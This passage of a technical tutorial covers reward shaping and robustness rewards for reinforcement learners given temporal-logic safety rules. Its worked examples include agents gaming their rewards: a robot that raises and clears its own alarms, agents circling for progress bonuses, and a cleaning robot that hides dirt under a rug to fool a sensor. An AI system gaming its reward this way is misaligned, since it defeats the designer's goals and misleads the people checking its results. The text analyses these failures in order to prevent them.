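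Cai and Vasile leave safety during training to a separate module. It checks the robot's actions against a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and changes any action that would lead out of the safe set. The robot starts with a partial model of its motion and learns the unknown part from data, so the module can guarantee safety only with a certain probability. The shaping rewards help the robot find a policy for the task and do not contribute to this guarantee.

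Learners also rarely find an exactly optimal policy. Shaping preserves the differences in return between policies, so a policy within 0.05 of the best shaped return is also within 0.05 of the best original return. Such a policy may still be unsafe. With the true penalty of 2, the long route's return is only 0.046 higher than the short route's, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.05 could choose the short route and fall one time in ten. No potential can widen that gap, but raising the true penalty to 10 would widen it to about 0.85.

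Large potentials, like large penalties, may also make such small gaps harder for a neural network to estimate. Bahrpeyma reports that in 2025 experiments by Müller and Kudenko, adding a constant to the potential changed how much shaping helped deep learners, although in theory it should make no difference. So a designer who relies on policy invariance still has to measure how often the trained network breaks the rule.

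## Rewarding progress through the automaton

A reward that arrives only when a run satisfies the whole formula can be too rare to learn from. Suppose a robot must complete three sub-tasks in order, and random exploration completes each one in a tenth of the episodes that reach it. The robot then satisfies the formula in about one episode in 1,000, and until then no reward reinforces its partial successes. Designers therefore often add a bonus when the automaton moves closer to acceptance. With a bonus for the first sub-task, the learner receives its first reward after about ten episodes.

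Automaton bonuses can make learning much faster. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a learner with these bonuses converged on a three-step task in 75 episodes. Without them, it satisfied the task with an average probability of 5.67% after the same amount of training, though it eventually did about as well. But a bonus, unlike a difference in potentials, can change which policy is optimal.

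### A robot that raises its own alarms

*RLAF* (2025) describes one of the simplest schemes. The agent earns 1 for each automaton transition that completes a subgoal and loses 0.1 on every other step, and the episode ends when the automaton accepts. The total bonus is limited if the subgoals form a fixed sequence, because the agent can complete each one only once per episode, but an automaton with a loop doesn't impose this limit.

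The alarm automaton has a loop, from idle to the countdown and back. Suppose the designer pays 0.5 each time the robot clears an alarm by stopping in time, and the robot can set off the alarm itself. Raising an alarm takes one move and clearing it takes another. The robot could instead finish its task in one move, which earns 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the first bonus is worth 0.45 and each later one is worth 0.81 times the one before, so endless repetition is worth

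0.45/(1 − 0.81) = 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37.

The optimal policy therefore never finishes the task. Any bonus above about 0.21 has this effect. A penalty of 0.1 for the move that raises the alarm would reduce the loop's value only to 1.84.

This robot clears every alarm, so it satisfies the alarm rule with probability 1. With the unreliable brakes from the earlier example, it misses the deadline after 4% of alarms, so repeating the loop forever is certain to cause a violation eventually. Even if the robot earns nothing after the violation, the loop is worth about 1.80, compared with 1 for finishing the task safely. A violation penalty of 5 would lower the loop's value to 1.12, which is still optimal. The penalty would have to exceed about 5.85 for finishing safely to be the better choice.

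Giving the bonus only once per episode removes the endless loop but not the incentive to raise an alarm. A robot that raises one alarm, clears it and then finishes the task collects 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26, still more than 1.

Potentials remove the incentive completely. Let the potential be 0 when the automaton is idle and −0.5 when an alarm is pending. Raising an alarm then earns 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.45, and clearing it by stopping earns 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. Discounted to the start of the cycle, the total is −0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so the reward for stopping only offsets the earlier penalty for raising the alarm.

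But potentials do not discourage violations. If a missed deadline ends the episode, the final potential must be 0, so missing the deadline earns the same 0.5 as clearing the alarm. In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) note that potential-based shaping in reward machines can give positive rewards to actions that lead to violation states.

### Bonuses for distance to acceptance

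Kwon and colleagues calculate bonuses from the automaton instead of choosing them by hand. Their method covers co-safe formulas. Any run that satisfies such a formula does so within finitely many steps. *(¬fall) U goal* (reach the goal without falling first) is co-safe, but *G ¬fall* (never fall) is not, so the method can include a safety rule only as a condition that must hold until a goal is reached.

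Every accepting state has distance 0. For any other state q that can reach acceptance, the distance is the smallest value, over all next states q′, of

d(q′) + log₂(number of possible labels / number of labels that lead from q to q′).

A transition adds 1 to the distance if half of all labels trigger it, and 3 if one in eight do. A state that cannot reach acceptance gets a large fixed distance, equal to the number of propositions times the number of automaton states.

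In the paper's example, a robot in a grid must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 after the first flag, 0 after both, and 15 if the robot touches the yellow flag first. The starting distance is 2 because two of the eight labels contain both orange and blue, which allows for the unlikely event that the robot collects both flags in a single step. Collecting them one at a time would give a distance of 4. The distance reflects how many labels trigger a transition, which may have little to do with how hard the transition is to make in the grid.

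The progression reward equals the reduction in distance, but it is 0 if the distance increases or if the automaton could later return to the state it has just left. The second condition removes any reward for the alarm loop, because the automaton can always go from idle back to the countdown. Clearing an alarm would then earn nothing, so the progression reward would not help the robot learn to do it.

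Even without loops, discounting can favour partial success. Kwon and colleagues compare three policies, with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 25 moves:

| Policy | Progression reward | Hybrid reward | Adaptive progression reward | Adaptive hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a blue flag in 10 moves, then run out of time | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 | −0.52 |
| Collect the orange flag in 16 moves and a blue one 4 moves later | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 | 12.97 |
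| Drive onto the yellow flag in 5 moves | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.35 |

Under the progression reward, the best of the three policies collects one nearby flag and never completes the task. The hybrid reward is meant to discourage such delay by subtracting a tenth of the current distance for each step that leaves the automaton state unchanged. It also multiplies the progress bonuses by 0.9. Under this reward, the best of the three policies drives straight onto the forbidden flag, because failure ends the episode and stops the penalties. Kwon and colleagues report that increasing the penalty weight would not change this.

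These returns are calculated, not observed in a trained agent, but they show that a reward derived entirely from a correct formula can rank a certain violation above completing the task safely.

### Adaptive rewards and their guarantee

Kwon and colleagues correct the ranking by adjusting the distances during training. After every N episodes, the software checks how often the agent completes the task. If the success rate is below a threshold, it adds a constant θ to the distance of every automaton state that is no closer to acceptance than the best state the current policy reaches. Transitions among those states earn the same reward as before, because both distances rise equally, but a transition from one of them to a state closer to acceptance earns θ more.

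Suppose the current policy collects one flag and θ is 100. After one update, the second flag is worth 101 instead of 1, so completing the task has by far the highest return (last two columns of the table). The adaptive hybrid reward also divides the weight on the charges by θ at each update, so that weight shrinks toward zero.

The paper proves that after finitely many updates, some optimal policy achieves the best possible task progression, assuming episodes of at most H steps and a sufficiently large θ. In the proof's worst case, θ must exceed the current shortfall in return divided by pγᴴ⁻¹, where p is the probability of the path that makes the progress. A designer needs to know p to calculate this bound. With p = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and H = 25, θ must exceed about 125 times the shortfall.

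No θ satisfies the condition at every update, because the shortfall can grow with θ. Suppose the first learned policy drives onto the yellow flag, as the hybrid reward encourages. The first update makes the first flag worth about θ but leaves the second at 1. The second update makes both worth about θ. After either update, collecting the nearby blue flag still has a higher return than completing the task, however large θ is. A third update makes the second flag worth about 2θ, and completing the task becomes the best of the three policies. So the theorem's conclusion holds in this example, but only because the updates continue.

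A more serious limitation for safety is that task progression is defined as the best automaton state a policy can reach with any positive probability. For the two-route robot and *(¬fall) U goal*, both routes can reach the goal, so both have perfect task progression, even though the robot falls on the short one 10% of the time. If reaching the goal earns a bonus of B, the short route is worth 0.81B and the long one 0.6561B. The progression reward is never negative, so the only penalty for a fall is the missed bonus. Increasing θ increases B but leaves the short route optimal, so the theorem does not make the reward faithful.

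In experiments, agents trained with the adaptive rewards generally completed tasks earlier and more often than those trained with reward-machine methods that used potential-based shaping. The test environments included a grid of offices, a taxi, a box of coloured balls and a running robot. In most deterministic versions, the agents with adaptive rewards reached a success rate of 1. The exception was the office grid with noisy actions, where two of the reward-machine methods did better. Kwon and colleagues suggest this is because their agent fetched coffee from the closer machine and then faced a longer route to the remaining sub-goals.

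The adaptive rewards had the clearest advantage when part of the task was impossible, for example because the office was blocked. This is useful if partial completion has value. It may have none for a safety requirement, so a designer should check that the automaton's intermediate states are acceptable places to stop.

### Rewards for completing cycles

Formulas such as "visit the red, yellow and green regions forever and never enter the blue one" require the agent to keep returning to an accepting state. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme for this case called CyclER. Before training, CyclER lists every path through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and every path from one accepting state to the next, called a cycle, leaving out unnecessary loops. Each transition in a path or cycle of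 n transitions gives a reward of 1/n.

The agent might follow several of these paths, and some may be impossible in the environment. CyclER therefore assigns rewards only once the agent reaches an accepting state or the episode ends, using the path that gives the highest total. In one example, the agent visits red and then green before the episode ends. The path that requires all three colours at once gives no reward. The path that requires red, followed by yellow and green together, gives 1/2. The path through red, green and yellow separately gives 1/3 twice, so the agent receives 2/3.

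Without a further rule, an agent could collect bonuses forever by going round a loop that contains no accepting state. CyclER rewards each transition at most once until the agent reaches an accepting state. The policy needs a record of which transitions have already been rewarded as an input, as well as the automaton state.

For the alarm rule, idle can serve as the accepting state. Each idle move completes a cycle with one transition, and raising and clearing an alarm completes a cycle with two. Both cycles give a total reward of 1. CyclER uses eventual discounting, so the extra move doesn't reduce the longer cycle's value. Repeating either cycle forever therefore has the same value, and the robot gains nothing by raising alarms.

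Shah and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest CyclER return is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. They assume a bound M on the expected time of the last accepting visit in runs that fail, and require

γ ≥ (1 − ε)^(1/(M+1)).

If failing runs last 1,000 steps on average before their final accepting visit and ε is 0.1, then γ must be at least about 0.9999. So the designer has to know something about how failures happen in the environment, as with earlier faithful rewards.

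The guarantee is approximate partly because bonuses earned before a failure still count toward the return. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a successful run has a return of 10. One policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails by entering the blue region after earning 2/3 in bonuses. Another succeeds with probability 0.905 and otherwise fails before earning any. The first has an expected return of about 9.07 and the second 9.05, so the less safe policy has the higher return.

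A separate task reward adds another condition. The agent maximises the task return plus λ times the formula's return, and Shah and colleagues prove that policies with the highest formula return remain optimal if

λ > (r_max − r_min)/(g(1 − γ)).

Here γ is the task's discount factor, and g is a positive gap in formula return between the best policies and all others. With task rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, λ must exceed 1,000. The gap is usually unknown, so the researchers tune λ by experiment. With continuous states and actions there may be no gap, because policies can come arbitrarily close to the best one.

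### Loops and concealment under other rewards

The best-known case of an agent exploiting a progress reward predates this work on automata. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The circling described earlier came from a hand-written reward rather than one derived from a formula. Rewarding an agent for getting closer to a goal can cause circling if moving away isn't penalized, because the agent approaches the goal during part of every lap. The alarm loop works the same way, but the bicycle experiment is evidence about progress rewards in general, not about automata.

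Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a similar loop in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. A language model wrote reward functions from a plain-English description of the environment, without a temporal-logic formula. In one task, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps added up to 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. Unlike an automaton bonus, this reward didn't depend on progress through the task.

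The researchers then gave the language model the results of short training runs, with warnings about likely faults, and asked for revisions. Success on this task was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with a single generated function and 97.6% with revisions. Part of the gain came from better instructions. When the single-function and revision methods received the same description and general warnings, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision.

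*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot that hides dirt rather than exploiting a loop. In a 5 × 5 grid, the robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. It receives a hand-written reward when more squares look clean to a sensor, and potential-based shaping guides it towards dirt and the bin. After 500 episodes, the final policy covered two squares and delivered no dirt, yet the reported sensor score was 23 out of a possible 24. The shaping could not have fixed this, because covering dirt was already optimal under the sensor reward.

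Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying it at the end. The new policy covered no dirt, delivered two of the four pieces, and got the same sensor score of 23. The penalty may not account for all the improvement, because this agent trained for 800 episodes and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. Osei also used only one grid layout. The equivalent fault in an automaton is a proposition such as *clean* that becomes true when the robot hides the dirt.

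### Signs in the training log

A designer can detect the alarm loop by logging the base reward separately from the bonuses and counting each automaton transition. During training, the return rises while the task completion rate falls towards zero, and episodes lengthen until they reach the time limit. With a limit of 100 moves, the looping robot clears 50 alarms per episode, each time taking the automaton from countdown to idle, and collects 25 in undiscounted bonuses, compared with 1 for a robot that finishes at once.

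The log should also record success on the complete task, because the rate of satisfying the alarm rule would stay at 100% if the brakes were reliable. If success is measured with the same sensor as the reward, as it could be in Osei's grid, the log will record concealed dirt as a success.

Longer episodes and repeated transitions do not always indicate a failure. A robot that learns not to fall has longer episodes, and a patrol robot has to repeat its accepting transitions. Some failures also shorten episodes. Under the hybrid reward in the flag example, the policy that drives onto the yellow flag ends its episodes after 5 moves, while completing the task takes 20.

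Wang and colleagues automated one of these checks. Their software warns of possible reward hacking when the mean return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. It would catch the alarm loop but not the robot on the yellow flag, whose undiscounted return is −0.8. That robot would instead trigger a warning that the shaping may be too weak, because its return and success rate are both below 0.1. If a designer responded by increasing the penalties, the same policy would still have the highest return.

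The reward-hacking check also gives false alarms. On one key-finding task, mean success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed the check, although each figure came from only three runs. On running and hopping tasks with no recorded success signal, the success rate was always 0 and the return was high, so the check gave a warning after every trial run. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

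## Rewarding the degree to which a formula is satisfied

A robot that stops a centimetre short of its goal and a robot that never leaves its dock both violate *F goal*, so a reward for satisfying the formula gives them the same score. Signal temporal logic (STL) can distinguish them because its basic statements, called predicates, are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the distance to the obstacle is at least 1 metre". Each predicate therefore has a margin as well as a truth value, and STL combines the margins into a robustness value for the whole formula. Like bonuses for progress through an automaton, a reward based on this value gives a learner credit for getting close, but it can also make an unsafe policy optimal.

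### Calculating a robustness value

STL puts time limits on its operators, so F[0,7] *goal* means "reach the goal within 7 time units". Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the standard rules, which start from the predicates and work outwards:

- A predicate's value is the margin by which it holds. For "distance at least 1 metre", this is the distance minus 1, which is negative when the robot is too close.
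- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle and eventually come within 0.5 metres of a goal. Over five steps, its distances and margins in metres are:

| Step | Distance to obstacle | Obstacle margin | Distance to goal | Goal margin |
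|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The "always" part has the value 0.3 and the "eventually" part 0.4. "And" takes the smaller value, so the robustness value is 0.3. The run satisfies the formula, and would still satisfy it if every distance were wrong by slightly less than 0.3 metres. If the robot had passed the obstacle at 0.8 metres, the value would be −0.2, however close it came to the goal. A positive value guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value guarantees that it violates it, but a value of exactly 0 is possible in either case.

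### Turning the value into a reward

The simplest method is to give the robustness value as a single reward at the end of each episode. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) do this in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. They object to STL's requirement of a time limit on every operator, because a limit that is too tight can make a task impossible for the robot's hardware. Their alternative, truncated linear temporal logic, applies to episodes of any length and makes time limits optional. The learner still receives no reward until the episode ends.

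Aksaray and colleagues instead give a reward at every step, based on a sliding window. Their method covers formulas like "always φ" or "eventually φ", where φ concerns only a limited stretch of time. In the alarm rule, φ is "if the bell rings, stop within two steps", so three consecutive states are enough to evaluate it. The learner treats the last three states as one enlarged state, and the reward depends on the robustness value of φ over that window.

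The enlarged state space grows quickly with the length of the window. In one of their experiments, a grid of 16 squares has 676 possible three-step histories. A 30-step deadline on the same grid would produce about 10²⁶ histories. The product of the grid and the 32-state deadline automaton has only 16 × 32 = 512 states, but the automaton doesn't record margins. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) calls the history-based approach intractable for long-horizon formulas.

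The sum of the per-step rewards also has to approximate a minimum or maximum. Aksaray and colleagues use exponentials, because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials. If r is the window's value and β is a positive constant, the reward is e^(βr) for an "eventually" formula and −e^(−βr) for an "always" formula. This is justified because (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)) exceeds the largest of the n values by at most (log n)/β, which is about 0.05 for β = 50 and 13 windows.

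### Early experiments

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) introduced the formulation of maximising expected robustness. This paper and the 2016 one both compare learners trained on robustness values with learners trained only on whether they satisfy the formula. The tasks use small simulated grids with noisy motion, and the two learners in each comparison train for the same number of episodes, between 300 and 2,000.

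| Task | Runs satisfying the formula, trained on satisfaction only | Runs satisfying the formula, trained on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a blue region, then stay out of blue briefly (2015) | 100% | 100% |
| Keep visiting a blue and a green region, each within 4 time units (2015) | 0% | 100% |
| Reach a region within 7 steps (2016) | 99.9% | 100% |
| Keep visiting two regions, each within 2 steps (2016) | 73.2% | 93.6% |

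Both papers attribute the gap on the repeated tasks to partial credit. A robot that comes close to alternating between the regions on time has a higher robustness value than one that wanders, so the learner can improve gradually. Without partial credit, the learner searches at random until it happens to satisfy the formula. The results are evidence about learning speed, because no policy can satisfy a formula more often than the policy that maximises the satisfaction probability, so the learner that scored 0% had not found its optimal policy.

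Li, Vasile and Belta tested a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, a hand-tuned reward based on distances did about as well as the robustness reward. When it had to visit three goals in order, the robustness reward did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from a reward with a few fixed bonuses and penalties. The researchers scored every method by robustness, which favours the learner trained on it.

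They also trained a real Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. The formula required the gripper to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, stay closed until it got there and stay open afterwards. The robot trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials, while the one trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open its gripper.

The published robustness formula for this task has an error in its safety clause. The clause takes the larger of the margins for the table and the toaster, but "avoid both" requires the smaller. As printed, the clause would be positive even with the gripper inside the toaster, as long as the gripper was clear of the table. The software generates the reward from the temporal-logic formula, so the error may be only in the paper.

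### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Many optimisation methods need a gradient, which measures how the reward changes with small changes in the trajectory. An exact minimum has no gradient where two terms tie. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) replaces each minimum and maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) proposes another smooth version that also approaches the exact value as its parameters grow.

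Smoothing errors affect safety rules and goals differently. A smoothed minimum is never above the exact one, so a positive value for an "always" formula still guarantees that the run satisfies it. A smoothed maximum can be too high, so an "eventually" formula can get a positive value even when the run violates it. With β = 9 and 200 steps, as in the 2017 experiments, the error can reach (log 200)/9, or about 0.59. A car that stays parked 0.5 units outside its goal for the whole episode would then have a smoothed value of about +0.09 for "eventually reach the goal".

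The 2017 paper also claims that for large enough β, every trajectory that is optimal for the exact value is optimal for the smoothed one. This can fail when trajectories tie. For example, two runs with obstacle margins of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.0) have the same exact minimum, but the second has a higher smoothed minimum for every β. The failure is harmless here because the smoothed value selects the run with more clearance.

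The smoothed reward for the paper's first task, "eventually reach the goal and always avoid the obstacle", contains a more serious error. The printed expression turns "eventually" into "always", so it can be positive only if the car is inside the goal throughout. Maximising it would still drive the car towards the goal, which may explain why training could succeed anyway.

In the experiments, a simulated car learned to reach one goal after about 30 rounds of training and to visit three goals in order after about 50. With a larger β, the car learned faster and performed better, but the gains shrank as β grew. On the harder task, the method clearly outperformed a learner that received the exact robustness value at the end of each episode.

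### Quantitative monitors

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) calculate a graded reward at every step without storing the history. Their quantitative reward monitor is a state machine with registers that hold running minimums and maximums. Every proposition has a value from 0 to 1. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the proposition *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. The number of monitor states and transitions grows linearly with the length of the formula.

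Values from 0 to 1 have no sign to separate satisfaction from violation. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, so if a proposition p has value 0.5, the contradiction "p and not p" also has value 0.5. In STL, such a contradiction can never have a positive value.

The monitors therefore treat safety formulas separately. Once a run violates one, the reward stays at a fixed number, zero or negative, for the rest of the episode, and the run earns nothing from its other formulas. The loss of later rewards is the only penalty for the violation unless the fixed number is negative, which adds a further penalty.

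Rewarding an agent at every step with the highest degree of satisfaction reached so far can also discourage it from finishing. Suppose reaching the goal ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.9, and the degree of satisfaction is 0.9 when a robot is next to the goal. Staying there forever gives a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while entering the goal gives a return of 1.

The researchers compared quantitative monitors with Boolean monitors, which reward only full satisfaction, and with each environment's handcrafted reward. They used 12 standard environments and a separate measure of task completion that the agents never saw. Six of the results, averaged over training episodes, were:

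| Environment | Handcrafted reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |
| Island Navigation | 96.81% | 76.37% | 76.72% |
| Sokoban | 50.23% | 52.00% | 53.15% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one on task completion in 11 of the 12 environments, by a wide margin on Acrobot and Pendulum but only slightly on most of the small grids. Frozen Lake is an exception to the paper's claim that quantitative monitors consistently match or outperform Boolean ones. Adalat and Belardinelli note that in small grids, straight-line progress can be misleading because it ignores obstacles. The handcrafted reward had the highest score in nine environments. Task completion doesn't measure how often an agent broke a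 safety rule, so the table can't show which reward was safest.

### How a higher average can mean more violations

Suppose again that a robot must stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle. A risky policy passes it at 2 metres in 90% of runs, with a robustness value of +1, and hits it in the other 10%, with a value of −1. A cautious policy always passes at 1.2 metres, with a value of +0.2.

| | Risky policy | Cautious policy |
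|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected robustness | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0.2 |

Maximising expected robustness selects the policy that hits the obstacle in one run in ten, and would still select it if its collision rate were anything below 40%. To reverse the ranking at a rate of 10%, a collision would need a value below −7, but the lowest possible value is −1 because a distance can't be negative. Multiplying every value by the same positive number wouldn't change the ranking. Bozkurt and colleagues give this kind of failure as their reason for maximising the satisfaction probability instead.

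Jones and colleagues nevertheless claim that for certain "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. They mainly assume that robustness never falls as the robot moves deeper into the goal region. Suppose a robot can either reach a small goal region safely, with a robustness of +0.2, or try for the centre of a large one, with a robustness of +1 if it succeeds and a 10% chance of getting trapped outside at −1. This example appears to meet all their assumptions, yet the risky choice again has the higher expected robustness. Their proof varies the satisfaction probability while keeping the margins of successful runs fixed, but changing the policy can change both.

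The exponential rewards from 2016 shift the ranking of policies in opposite directions for "always" and "eventually" formulas. For an "always" formula with one window per run, a β above about 1.7 penalizes violations heavily enough to make the cautious policy optimal. For an "eventually" formula with β = 50, a window with value +1 earns e⁵⁰ and one with value +0.2 earns only e¹⁰. A policy that reaches +1 once in a quadrillion runs and otherwise fails would then have a higher expected reward than one that always reaches +0.2. Aksaray and colleagues' proof of near-optimality does not hold here because it moves a logarithm outside an expectation, which is valid only when outcomes aren't random.

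### What a minimum leaves out

Even when outcomes are certain, the robustness value of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment. A robot that comes as close as 1.3 metres to the obstacle once gets the same value as one that stays at 1.3 metres all day. After a collision, nothing the robot does can raise the episode's value, so the learner gets no information about which later actions were good. Li, Vasile and Belta see this as an advantage because the learner concentrates on whichever part of the task is currently the bottleneck.

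When margins are measured in different units, which one is smallest depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 metre from the obstacle and also arrive before a deadline. Route A has 0.3 metres of clearance to spare and arrives 5 seconds early. Route B has 0.2 metres to spare and arrives 20 seconds early. With distances in metres, the routes' smallest margins are 0.3 and 0.2, so route A is optimal and the seconds have no effect. With distances in centimetres, the smallest margins are 5 and 20, so route B is optimal.

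A smaller violation may also have no effect on the value when there is a larger one. A robot that arrives 20 seconds late has a value of −20 whether or not it also hits the obstacle, because the value for a collision is only −1 metre.

### Repairs and their costs

Normalisation divides each margin by a typical size so that the margins have similar ranges. Li, Vasile and Belta did this by hand for the toaster task, where the gripper's opening ran from 0 to 100, a different scale from the positions. The designer still has to decide how many seconds are worth a metre, and normalisation doesn't change the ranking of the risky and cautious policies.

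With averaging, every moment affects the score. Researchers have proposed several averaged and cumulative measures, including some that *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) cites. However, a plain average of the margins can be positive despite a violation. If the robot in the five-step example had passed 0.8 metres from the obstacle, its obstacle margins would still average +0.76.

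One way to keep the correct sign is to set the positive margins to zero before averaging if any margin is negative. But this makes the original problem worse, because a collision that lasts one step in 100 then has a value of −0.01 instead of −1. If the other values stay at +1 and +0.2, the risky policy remains optimal until it collides in about 79% of runs.

Rewarding only the sign of the value removes the problem. If the reward is 1 at the end of an episode with a positive value and 0 otherwise, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula (ignoring values of exactly 0), so the reward is faithful. However, it gives no partial credit, which left one learner in the 2015 experiments with no successes.

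The sign must apply to the whole run rather than to each window. Aksaray and colleagues' satisfaction-only reward for "always" formulas is close to −1 for each violating window and 0 for the rest. A policy that violates one window in 20% of runs has an average total reward of about −0.2, while one that violates ten windows in 10% of runs averages about −1, so the first policy gets the higher reward even though it breaks the rule in twice as many runs.

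Bozkurt and colleagues treat each measurement as slightly noisy, so a condition holds with some probability instead of being simply true or false. A robot exactly on the boundary of a region counts as inside it with probability 0.5, and one well inside counts with probability 1. Their reward machine tracks these probabilities along with the clocks for any deadlines. They prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In simulation, they report higher satisfaction rates than with robustness rewards.

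A return below 1 is harder to interpret because, when a formula has two requirements, the machine splits the probability equally between them. A run that meets one and violates the other can therefore earn half the maximum. A policy that always completes its task and always breaks the safety rule could earn 0.5, more than a policy that meets both requirements in 45% of runs and neither in the rest. The machine's memory can grow without limit, so the software caps it and treats anything that doesn't fit as a failure.

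### When the margin is worth rewarding

Margins are useful when sensors are noisy or the real robot differs from the simulated one. A policy that always clears the obstacle by 1 centimetre in simulation satisfies the formula there with probability 1, but a small steering error could make it unsafe. Robustness also helps when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, as Jones and colleagues point out, but maximising robustness still favours policies that come closer to satisfying it.

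If only learning speed matters, a designer can reward the sign of the robustness value at the end of the episode and use the robustness value of the run so far as the potential in potential-based shaping. This gives partial credit without changing which policy is optimal.

A designer who needs a certain margin can cap the reward at that margin. With a cap of 0.2, the risky policy's expected value falls to 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08, and the cautious policy keeps its 0.2. No policy can average more than the cap, so if some policy always achieves the required margin, only policies that do so with probability 1 are optimal. This guarantee fails if the cap is too high. For example, with a cap of 0.5, the risky policy averages 0.35 and is optimal again.

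*Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* also maximises robustness while guaranteeing a chosen minimum, but measures it in time instead of distance. It uses mixed integer linear programming rather than trial and error, so the minimum is a constraint and doesn't depend on the size of a reward.

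## Testing whether the trained policy is safe

A policy can earn a high return and still break its rule, whichever reward it learned from, so a safety test has to count violations directly. The designer first freezes the policy and switches off random exploratory actions. For each test episode, the designer records the base return without penalties or shaping, whether the robot completed the task, and whether the automaton entered a violated state. Task completion matters because a robot can avoid every violation by never leaving its charger.

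### Checking the policy against a model

If a finite model of the environment exists, model-checking software can calculate the exact probability that the trained policy satisfies the formula. Fixing the policy removes every choice from the product MDP and leaves a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. The software calculates the probability from this chain.

In *Mungojerrie*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) describe the tool they used to check their earlier experiments with Q-learning. The tool reads an automaton or LTL formula and a model written in PRISM, a standard language for probabilistic systems. It trains a policy using a chosen reward and a learning algorithm such as Q-learning, then builds the Markov chain for that policy and checks it.

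In one example, a gambler with 5 units makes fair bets until she has 7 or nothing, and she violates the formula if her wealth falls to 1 unit more than once. Fair bets keep her expected wealth at 5, so no policy can reach 7 with probability above 5/7 (about 0.714). The tool learned a policy that achieves this maximum by never letting her wealth fall to 1. Betting one unit every time would satisfy the formula with probability 25/36 (about 0.694). A model checker can distinguish the two policies immediately, whereas a tester would need about 2,000 episodes to estimate either probability to within 0.02.

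The checker can also compute the highest probability of satisfying the specification that any policy can achieve. If the learned policy satisfies it with probability 0.8 and the maximum is 1, the reward or the training is the problem. If the maximum is also 0.8, retraining can't help, and the designer has to change the environment or the requirement.

A policy trained with a faithful reward still needs to be tested. Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning with two automata for the same formula, (FG x) ∨ (GF y), on a model with 108 decision points in two long chains. After 2,000 episodes, one automaton reliably led to a policy that satisfied the formula with probability 1. With the other, most runs produced a policy that satisfied it with probability 0.5, because a long stretch of x could lead the agent to commit too early to staying in x forever.

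Version 1.0 of the tool handles only finite sets of states and actions, and its answer applies to the model rather than to the real robot. It also can't detect a misstated requirement, such as a formula that is always true.

### What violation-free episodes prove

Without a model, the designer has to test the policy on sampled episodes. The calculation is the same as for the leaking docks, with episodes in place of steps. A policy that breaks the rule in 1% of episodes has probability 0.99ⁿ of completing n independent episodes without a violation, and this probability drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 episodes without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 1%. If one episode has a violation, the designer needs 473 episodes in total to establish the same bound.

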